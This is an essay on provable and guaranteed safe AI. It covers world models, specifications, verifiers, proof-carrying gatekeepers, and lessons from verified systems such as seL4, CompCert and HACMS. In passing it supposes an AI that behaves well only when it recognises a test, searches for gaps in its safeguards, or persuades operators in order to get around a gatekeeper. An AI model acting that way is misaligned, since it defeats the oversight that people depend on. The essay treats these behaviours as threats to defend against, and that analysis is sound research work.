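# How Researchers' Training Shapes Their Judgment of Provable AI Safety

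## What provable AI safety proposes, and what is disputed

Provable AI safety is the proposal that the safety of advanced AI systems should rest on mathematical proof, not on testing alone. For example, before a powerful system took control of an electricity grid, someone would have to prove that its behaviour stays within agreed limits, and a machine would check the proof. The idea extends formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case covered by a mathematical model of the system. Chip makers and developers of some critical software have relied on formal verification for decades.

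Researchers who agree that advanced AI could be dangerous disagree sharply about provable AI safety. Proponents regard proof as a safeguard that would hold even against a system cleverer than its makers. Critics think that nobody will obtain such proofs, or that the proofs would cover the wrong thing. These researchers trained in fields that treat proof very differently, including formal methods, programming languages, control theory and machine learning, so their training may explain part of the disagreement. This is hard to test without knowing what each person thinks the proof would be about.

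### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to be practical by hand, so mathematicians and programmers write formal proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks them. The work used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour by Hales's count, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

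The machine checks the proof against a statement, but a person has to get the statement right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. A beginner stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might write that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation.

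That slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. The danger is a statement that is true but weaker than its author meant. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant will certify it. The specification (the precise statement of what a system must do or must never do) must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Such gaps are hard to see in larger statements. Xena describes a 2026 proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and its author knows of no human who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully.

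A checked proof also depends on the checker. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing a new checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Mathematicians then used it on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. Improving the checker reduces the risk of accepting a faulty proof, but not the risk that the theorem is misstated. The strictest procedure for untrusted proofs in Lean's manual, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, still assumes that people have stated the theorem correctly.

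An AI system acts on people and equipment, so a proof about its actions, unlike a proof about whole numbers, needs a mathematical description of those people and that equipment, called the world model. The proof holds in the real world only as far as the world model is accurate.

### The two founding papers

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, say proof is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work). They argue that finding a proof can mean searching an exponentially large space, but checking one is quick. The checker can also be short, and one for Metamath, a formal proof language, takes 300 lines of Python. Because no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement, people could let an AI they do not trust search for proofs, as long as it does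 not write the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the demand for proof into physical equipment. Computer chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance (known as proof-carrying code), and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Humans would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

They have a further argument for the word "only" in their title. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason that if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find it. This argument is weaker than it looks because, although a safe finite machine does have a proof of its safety, that proof might be a case-by-case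 list too long for anyone to write down. The argument also covers only the machine as described, and an adversary can attack whatever the description left out.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups this agenda with several related ones under the name guaranteed safe AI (GSAI). Its seventeen authors, who come from machine learning, formal methods and neighbouring fields, define GSAI as a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative safety guarantees. Their claim is more modest than "the only path", because the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm and the paper presents GSAI as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing.

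**The world model** describes how an AI system's outputs change its surroundings. Formally, it takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and what state comes next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know enough to choose one distribution. For example, the model can list the things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then establish that the system is safe in every listed case.

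This is also how proponents answer the complaint that no model matches reality. They want the model to be sound, meaning that whatever follows from it is true, but they don't insist that it be complete, meaning that everything true follows from it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework from among its co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 without giving an exact value. A model that allows for more behaviours than can really occur is an overapproximation, and anything proved of it also holds of the real system. Such caution can exclude beneficial options. For example, the same defence suggests guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, but concedes that the check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

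A proof assistant cannot confirm that a world model is sound, because soundness here is a claim about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They suggest including uncertainty about the model in the final probability of safety. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then an AI proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps and 37 per cent over a thousand. The value of ε can only come from observation.

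**The safety specification** assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a world model. Control engineers routinely write such specifications for drones that must stay inside a given region. A specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is harder to write, because the harm depends on many facts about the person asking, and people disagree about what counts as harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), offers a sample specification: the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below one in 10,000. The formula fits on two lines, but nearly all the difficulty lies in defining "harmed" and modelling what would have happened otherwise.

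**The verifier** works out how well the policy meets the specification, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof concise enough for humans to read and check is level 10. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Level 8 is still a form of testing, but with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities it has covered so far, so GSAI can rest on testing as well as proof. Some critics attack the promise of absolute certainty, but the 2024 definition requires less than that.

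One way to use the three components is to build a gatekeeper, a safeguard that lets an AI system act only if an accompanying proof passes a check. In Dalrymple's plan, the gatekeeper is made largely of AI. Some AI models help draft the world model and the specification, and humans audit every change. Other models search for the proof. Only the program that checks the finished proof is meant to be simple, and it is formally verified.

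### Three objects of proof

"Proving AI safe" can refer to at least three undertakings, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

A researcher might try to prove a property of a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. For example, they might prove that a network for recognising road signs will still report a stop sign in a particular photograph after any alteration that changes no pixel by more than a small amount. The proof covers only the network's inputs and outputs, so it needs no model of traffic, but it also cannot establish that a car will stop. Dalrymple makes the general point that specifications about inputs and outputs can capture this sort of robustness but no physical kind of safety.

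Others might try to prove that an AI's actions in the world are safe. For example, they might prove that an AI controller balancing an electricity grid will keep the chance of a blackout in the next hour below one in 10,000 under every pattern of demand the world model allows. Proving this kind of claim is the central aim of GSAI, and it requires all three components.

A third researcher might prove something about an artifact rather than about the AI itself. An artifact is a limited product of the AI system, such as a program or a controller, that can be checked separately from the system that made it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. People who rely on that code need to trust the specification and the checker, but they don't need to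 judge the AI's motives or understand how its network works.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write verified software quickly and at scale, but they predict that the provably safe systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They plan to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove things about the code. So two of the strongest advocates of proof agree with many of its critics about verifying a large network directly. ARIA's programme has moved in a similar direction. In the May 2026 version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and emphasises tools with which AI agents can produce verified artifacts. Calling someone an optimist or a pessimist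 about proof therefore tells us little unless we know which kind of system they have in mind.

### The empirical alternative, and research taste

Most of the work that competes with GSAI for money and people is empirical alignment research, in which researchers train, test and examine AI models to find and reduce unwanted behaviour. They might place a model in situations that could lead it to deceive a user, count how often it does so, then change the training and count again. This gives developers measured failure rates and specific failures they can repair, and it applies to models already in use.

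Proponents of GSAI stress how little a clean test result establishes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a driverless car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that is generous, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence the record supports only a rate below about three per million. The estimate also stops holding if conditions change, for instance if other drivers get used to driverless cars and grow more aggressive around them. Worse, a capable AI might recognise the test and behave well only there. An empirical researcher can reply that a world model is no better than the observations behind it, whereas a test at least runs on the actual system, with nothing abstracted away.

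Researchers have to commit years to one of these lines of work before they know the outcome. They choose partly by research taste, their sense of which problems are tractable and worth the effort. Taste informs two judgments about provable safety that are easily confused: whether a given proof is achievable, and whether it would be relevant, meaning that having it would reduce the danger that matters. Dalrymple reports both doubts, explaining that few people pursue quantitative guarantees because the common view is that they either won't work, or would take too long and add too little value. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sorts objections into much the same two categories, that the architecture won't work and that other approaches are a better use of resources.

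Researchers can disagree with a proposed proof's feasibility without doubting its value, or the reverse. A biologist might think a proof that a DNA synthesiser can never make a pathogen would be enormously valuable, but that nobody will ever obtain one. A machine learning researcher might accept that the road-sign proof is feasible but see no connection between it and the risk of losing control of AI. Different evidence is also relevant to each judgment. The verified zlib is a good reason to raise one's estimate of what AI can prove about software, but it gives someone who never expected compression bugs to be the problem almost no reason to change their mind about the value of such proofs.

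## What formal methods teaches: proof works, at a price, on what was specified

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify, build and verify hardware and software. Its best-known results support two opposite intuitions about AI. Proofs have removed bugs that ordinary use and testing missed in the parts of a system they cover. The remaining bugs tend to be just outside what the proof covers, where a better prover would not help.

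### A kernel, a compiler and a drone

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single mistake in it can undermine everything that runs on top. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as its designers could make it. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports what the team believes was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always behaves as its specification says. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has 200,000 lines, written in the proof assistant Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into general tools and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself.

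The team used a technique called refinement. They wrote an abstract specification, which describes what each request to the kernel does but not how, and a more detailed version that fixes the algorithms and data structures. They proved that the detailed version can do nothing the abstract one forbids, then that the C code can do nothing the detailed version forbids. Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts that must hold before and after every operation (for example, that no two objects overlap in memory). seL4 therefore cannot crash, loop forever or be compromised by a maliciously constructed request, as long as the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly and start-up code work correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled binary, which removed the need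 to trust the compiler.

The bugs found by the proof are the most persuasive part. Before the C proof began in earnest, several student projects had used the kernel and colleagues had started moving it to another processor. That work exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144, mostly typing errors and misreadings of the specification, and many of them could crash the kernel or create a security hole. The earlier use was only a light test, so the comparison exaggerates how many bugs serious testing would miss. Even so, anyone who has watched a proof expose 144 bugs in working code will find it hard to trust software just because people use it without trouble.

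*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The researchers built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result under the language standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the output and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested, including some that engineers use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC, a standard compiler on Linux, produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

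One of the eleven, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. Csmith still found six bugs in its front end, an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. Two more came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. In the vocabulary of guaranteed safe AI, that was an error in the world model. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stage, which improves the efficiency of the code. The corresponding stage of GCC contained 49 of the 79 bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in that compiler. By early 2011, after six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslation. Csmith cannot detect every kind of bug, since its programs contain no recursion or floating-point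 numbers, for instance, but it made each of the commercial compilers fail within hours.

seL4 and CompCert helped persuade DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund a test against human attackers, the HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how a team of professional hackers, the red team, first took over an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote its software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had six weeks with the new version, plus all its source code and design documents, and could not get in. Ordinary security engineering deserves some of the credit, because the original quadcopter had no security and even an unproved password check would have made the first attack harder.

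The next round better isolated what proof contributed. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions and gave the red team full administrator rights over one, which ran Linux and a camera application. The red team destroyed the camera application in mid-flight but could not leave its partition or disrupt the flight. In the final phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft starts to leave its permitted area. On an unmanned Boeing helicopter, malware planted by someone playing a traitor on the maintenance crew could not get past the geofence. DARPA reports that parts of the US government, the defence industry and commercial industry have since adopted the tools.

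The geofence closely resembles the gatekeeper that proponents of GSAI want, because both are small proved components that confine a large untrusted one. But the geofence enforces a rule about position and the partition enforces one about memory access, and engineers can define both rules exactly. The red team also could not touch the aircraft or attack its hardware, and no proof covered radio jamming.

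### What the proofs cost

Fisher and colleagues collected the costs of several verified systems, all from before AI could write such proofs:

| Verified system | Size | Development time | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years, excluding tools | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 person-years | Output 7 per cent slower than GCC's at its first level of optimisation |
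| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Under 5 person-years | 80 per cent of the speed of a simple unverified file system |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 lines of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 person-years | Faster than Google's own checker |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | 6 person-months | 24 per cent overhead on ten websites |

seL4 cost far more than CompCert although both are of production quality. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A compiler is correct if its output behaves like its input, which takes a sentence to say, whereas nobody can state concisely what a correct microkernel does. And a compiler works in separate passes that people can verify one at a time, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. Both reasons bear on AI, since "safe" is much harder to state than "a correct microkernel" and an AI system's surroundings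 do not divide into independent passes.

Some of the proof work must be redone whenever the software changes. Klein and colleagues added a simple system call in a day and repaired the proof in under a week. They later added a new kind of access right that the kernel creates on the fly and deletes after one use. This changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions that many other parts relied on.

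Researchers reduced this effort by designing the software to make the proof easier. The seL4 team verified the kernel for a single processor only and kept interrupts mostly switched off, because simultaneous activity makes proofs much harder. Fisher and colleagues draw on such experience to advise against verifying existing code and against verifying all the code. A trained neural network is an extreme case of existing code, since nobody chose its internal structure with a proof in mind. So even the field's successes give a reason to verify something smaller around the network rather than the network itself.

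### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Klein and colleagues anticipate a cynic's objection that their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept this, but answer that the specification is easier to reason about, because it is a third of the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of bugs are gone.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on its contents even if messages go missing or a machine fails. The researchers found none of the bugs in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the machines reach agreement, although they looked for protocol bugs specifically and spent more than eight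 months on the search.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer, for example, worked only if the operating system delivered each request in one piece, so the server failed when a request arrived in fragments. Three bugs were in the verification tools. When IronFleet's proving program crashed, the tool that called it misread the error message and reported success, so any program would have passed.

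The remaining two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to switch off its protection against duplicates, and the modified version still passed verification. In a bank, such a server might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the omission and did not consider this property part of correctness. The two groups disagreed about what the specification should require.

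For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are mature products with many more features and the verified ones are research prototypes. Their explanation for finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is still persuasive. A bug survives in verified code only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the checker has a gap in the same place, whereas in the shim layer the programmer's mistake is enough.

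People drew opposite lessons from the study as soon as it appeared. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Faria (2017) objected that the passage a colleague had quoted was misleading without the finding that the verified protocols had no bugs. Jones (2017) replied that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique produces the most reliable software given the same resources. That cannot be determined from the study, and critics of GSAI ask much the same question about money for AI safety.

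Students now learn this caution as part of their training. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* cover the bugs, including some in systems the course had already taught, such as IronFleet. IronFleet's boundary with the outside world was a few hundred lines of code. An AI that runs a laboratory would have a far larger boundary, and no manual describes most of what it would interact with.

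### Reliability without proof

Critics had argued in 1979 that proofs of programs could never earn the trust that mathematicians' proofs do. Tony Hoare, who devised the logic that the seL4 team would later use to reason about programs, raised a more awkward question from inside the field. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) asked why the feared disasters that had motivated such work never arrived. Twenty years earlier, researchers had reasonably expected that unreliable code would severely limit the size of programs. Instead, telephone exchanges were running tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Of several thousand deaths that one analysis attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten came from software errors, mostly wrong doses in radiation therapy.

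Hoare credits software's reliability mainly to good management, severe testing, continual debugging and deliberate over-engineering, and gives proof a small direct role. He argues that testing works better than logic suggests it should because it examines the people and methods that produce the code. If a well-run team's program passes a severe set of tests first time, the team's other work is probably sound too. Debugging works, in his account, because programmers fix the bugs that show up quickly, and those that remain hardly ever cause trouble. Hoare thinks theory shaped good practice indirectly, and he calls the step from requirements to specification the most crucial in the project.

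The argument about mosquitoes assumes that nobody is looking for the quiet ones, but attackers are. Fisher and colleagues write that safety engineers traditionally plan for random, independent failures, whereas security engineers face an informed adversary who can drive a system into its failure modes. Regehr, who helped to build Csmith, observes in a later essay also called *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that mainstream developers have not adopted correctness proofs at all. He says proofs about real software remain "almost unbelievably difficult", while lighter tools that scan code for shallow errors are widely used. Yet for security he knows of no better way out of the cycle of releasing software and patching it than full formal verification of security properties.

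How far Hoare's lesson applies to AI therefore depends on which failures one is worried about. If AI systems fail as telephone exchanges did, through faults that appear early and do limited damage, testing and repair may work as well as they did in 1996. Hoare's evidence gives little reason to rely on testing and repair if an AI system might search for the rare case in which its safeguards fail, or if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to make repairs.

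### Chips and ciphers

Chip designers use proof more routinely than most programmers, and they have learned its limits. They commonly prove that individual blocks of a processor are correct, such as the circuit that divides numbers, but rely on simulation for the complete chip, running huge numbers of chosen and random inputs through a software model of it. The usual automatic method, model checking, explores every state a circuit can reach. A circuit with 300 one-bit memory cells can have up to 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the method needs shortcuts even for modest designs. In 2023 engineers reported that a proof for one double-precision divider took seven and a half hours of computing, even after they had split the problem into parts.

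Engineers spend those hours only once, and can then assume the divider is correct in proofs about larger units. Better provers should also help. But someone still has to state what each block must guarantee to the blocks connected to it. Chip designers have strong financial reasons to prove a whole chip correct if they can, yet they still rely mostly on testing, so it's natural for them to expect that advanced AI will too.

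Cryptographers learned a different caution, that a security proof covers only the attacks its definition includes. When they call an encryption scheme provably secure, they usually mean that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. The definition of "broke" specifies what the attacker may see and do and what counts as success. Suppose it lets the attacker request decryptions but omits the error messages that a server sends when a request fails. Even if the proof is flawless, an attacker can still send altered messages, note which error each one triggers, and recover the secret text piece by piece. Real attacks have worked this way without contradicting any theorem.

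Cryptographers spent decades refining their definitions of security, and they still find mistakes in both the definitions and the proofs. Safety is a broader idea than security, so someone who has seen experts repeatedly get security wrong has good reason to doubt a first attempt at defining safety.

### The field's view of itself

Specialists in formal methods disagree about whether trustworthy systems require them. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 prominent figures in the field to answer 30 questions, and 130 did so. Asked whether people can design trustworthy systems without formal methods, 16.2 per cent of respondents answered "definitely", 21.5 per cent "probably", 33.1 per cent "probably not" and 29.2 per cent "definitely not". So more than a third of these specialists thought that engineers could probably or definitely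 do without formal methods.

The split may be smaller than it looks. Garavel and colleagues note that two respondents with the same opinion might answer "probably" and "probably not" if one was thinking of simple systems and the other of complex ones. Respondents also understood "formal methods" in at least four ways, from any use of mathematics in computing to full proof alone. Some complained that the survey had not defined "trustworthy", and experts in specification would presumably object to "prove that the AI is safe" as underspecified too.

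Formal methods researchers report largely human obstacles. Garavel and colleagues say that formal methods courses are shrinking at many universities, probably because people consider them too difficult, and that companies are moving engineers with this expertise to other work, especially AI. An earlier survey of 31 people in aerospace, which they cite, identified education, tools and the industrial environment as the three main barriers. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts. So most people who now judge provable AI safety have probably never verified a system themselves.

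### Two habits of judgment

People who have worked with these results tend to treat an unproved system as probably broken. To them, an AI model with a good record in safety tests looks like seL4 before its proof, with 16 known defects and 144 unknown ones. They expect it to have hidden failures that a capable adversary will find. This expectation supports the proponents' judgment that test results alone cannot justify giving a very capable system control of anything important. It also makes verified kernels, compilers and sandboxes look urgent, because an AI that is good at finding exploits will attack the kind of software that HACMS replaced. But this distrust doesn't show whether anyone can prove an AI's actions safe, because a system that is dangerous without a proof may still be far too complicated to have one.

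The same training teaches people to ask who wrote the specification before they ask whether the proof is correct. This hardly matters for a compression program, because anyone can see that decompressing a compressed file should return the original. But a guarantee that an AI will harm nobody depends heavily on who defined harm, who described the people and equipment involved, and which cases they forgot. Asking about the specification gives people reason to share the critics' doubt about the relevance of proofs, even if they expect provers to keep improving.

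Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing a specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether verification still succeeds, as it did for the sabotaged IronFleet server. A GSAI team could similarly give its verifier plans that human experts know to be harmful. Any plan that passed would expose a gap in the specification or the world model before an AI could find it.

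## What programming languages research teaches: make the program carry its proof

The seL4 team spent years on a proof about one kernel. Researchers who design programming languages and compilers usually want a guarantee for every program anyone writes in a language, so they can't prove each one by hand. Instead, they require the program's author either to write in a restricted form that a machine can check or to supply evidence along with the program. Many proponents of GSAI want to treat an advanced AI as that author.

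### Why no checker can judge every program

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Rice's theorem applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever read outside an array, which is a numbered row of items in memory. If we had such a checker, then for any program P we could build a new program that first runs P in a safe simulation and then deliberately reads outside an array. The new program would read outside an array exactly if P finishes, so the checker would tell us whether P eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. This is the halting problem, which people often raise against provable AI safety.

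Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that never accepts an unsafe program and sometimes rejects a safe one. Such a checker is sound but not complete, and programmers use one whenever they write in a language with a sound type system.

### Type systems

A type system sorts values into kinds, such as whole numbers, text and lists, and has rules for combining them. One rule might be that adding two whole numbers gives a whole number. The checker, normally part of the compiler, looks for a rule that covers each expression in the program. If no rule allows adding a number to text, the checker rejects any program that contains such an addition, even if that line would never run. Programmers put up with this because they can nearly always rewrite the program in a form that passes.

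Researchers justify the rules with a theorem about the whole language. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) describes the usual proof, which shows that each step of a well-typed program leaves it well-typed and that a well-typed program is never in an unsafe state. So no program that passes the checker can reach an unsafe state. Researchers have to prove this only once, and the result covers programs that nobody has written yet.

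A suitable type system can rule out every data race, a fault in which parts of a program interfere by using the same memory at the same time. Tests can only show that no race happened in the runs tested. The trading firm Jane Street reports that guarantees like the type system's help AI coding agents a great deal.

Ordinary types can establish that `a` is an array and `i` is a whole number, but not that `a` has an item numbered `i`. As Meijer (2025) points out in *Guardians of the Agents*, Java and .NET therefore check every array index while the program runs.

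### Proof-carrying code, step by step

With proof-carrying code, a computer can settle such questions before the program runs. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, devised it for an operating system that has to run a stranger's program inside its own kernel, at full speed. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the theory more fully. The scheme has four steps:

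1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations, the conditions on each, and the logical rules that a proof may use.
2. The program's author derives a formula from the code, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
3. The owner's computer derives the formula again from the code it received, then checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula.
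4. If the check succeeds, the program runs without further safety checks.

The third step also protects against tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes and the proof is no longer valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is also safe.

For example, this program adds up an array of n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
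    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy allows the program to read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n. The author supplies an invariant, a fact that holds at the start of every round of the loop. Here 0 ≤ i is enough. The verification condition then has three parts:

- At the start i is 0, so 0 ≤ i.
- If 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the policy allows the read.
- If 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1, so the invariant still holds in the next round.

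These three lines of arithmetic cover arrays of every length. If the author had mistakenly written i ≤ n in the loop, the middle part would have been "if 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i equals n. The author could not have proved it, so the owner's computer would not have run the program.

Suppose the program reads a[k], where k is a number that a user types in. Nobody can prove that the user will type a valid number, but the programmer can add a test so that the program reads a[k] only if 0 ≤ k < n and otherwise reports an error. The proof is then trivial. Necula recommends adding such tests where a proof would otherwise be hard to find.

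Design for verifiability means changing a program that is too hard to prove safe. Omohundro used this idea in a 2024 forum discussion of the AI proposals to answer the objection from the halting problem. Nobody can predict how long some searches will take, but a programmer can make the program stop searching after a fixed time and use a safe default, so that it provably finishes.

### Why checking is cheap, and what people still have to trust

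The program's author does the hard work of finding the invariants and the proof. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. According to Necula, a simple checker takes a couple of pages of code. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist and former doctoral student of Necula's, adds that authors usually understand their code better than its users do, so making each user analyse it from scratch would be wasteful.

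Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and pick out the network traffic an application wants. The kernel checked each filter's proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones in a standard system of the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory use as it ran. But the filters contained no loops, and a program found all their proofs automatically. Necula and Lee wrote that the difficulty of generating proofs automatically for larger programs was one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

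The field's main response was to have compilers write the proofs. Chlipala distinguishes two kinds of trustworthy compiler. A certified compiler, such as CompCert, comes with a proof that it always translates correctly. A certifying compiler instead produces a proof for each program it translates. Its users don't have to trust it, because a bad translation would lack a valid proof.

Users still have to trust the checker and the policy. Appel noted that one commercial system derived its verification conditions with 23,000 lines of C, and a bug there could make the computer check a proof of the wrong formula. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to make the trusted part as small as possible and got it below 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for various systems that run Java programs. They cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers had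 about one security bug per 3,000 lines, a rate that would mean about one in their whole trusted base.

Most of those lines are not the checker. The statement of what the checker should check takes up 1,865 of them:

| Part of the safety specification | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the processor's instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of a safe program | 105 |

In GSAI's terms, the world model is about 14 times as long as the safety rule, even though this "world" is a single chip with a published manual. The rule covers only illegal instructions and access to forbidden memory. Making the checker smaller does not shorten the world model.

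Thirty years after Necula and Lee, Linux developers are still working on the idea. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, and a built-in verifier rejects any it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. Under a set of patches proposed in November 2025, *bpf*, when the verifier could not establish a condition, such as that a read stays inside an array, it would send that condition to an untrusted program outside the kernel. That program would return a proof for a checker of about 5,000 lines to confirm. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) raised the question of whether developers can maintain a shared safety policy for such proofs. Even for small programs in one kernel, such a policy takes continuing work.

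### The gatekeeper argument

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof-carrying code a fundamental component of their approach, and they would require even an inscrutable AI to prove that the actions it recommends are safe. The AI can run any computation, but it can act on the world only through a gatekeeper, which checks each action's proof against a published policy. Since no AI can prove a false statement, every action that gets through meets the policy, whether the AI is well-meaning, hostile or faulty.

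This explains why people with this training tend to find two common objections irrelevant. One is that nobody understands a neural network's weights, but the gatekeeper never examines them, just as Necula's checker works the same way regardless of who wrote the program or how. In Chlipala's terms, the objection would matter if the AI had to be certified, but it only has to be certifying.

The other objection is that, because of the halting problem, no algorithm can decide whether every possible program is safe. But even an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict can submit a twenty-step plan that a machine can check quickly. If the AI can't prove that a plan is safe, it has to find another that is easier to prove. Undecidability therefore limits the system's usefulness without making it less safe. That limit can still be serious. A programmer could always add a test to the array program and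 report an error, but the controller of an electricity grid may have no safe default, because doing nothing can also cause a blackout.

The argument also assumes that the gatekeeper covers every way the AI can affect the world. Chlipala warns that a program that respects every memory boundary may still leak a secret through how long it takes to run, and that ruling this out requires a separate kind of specification. An AI can also act through the people who read what it writes, and a proof about its commands to a machine doesn't limit what it might persuade an operator to do.

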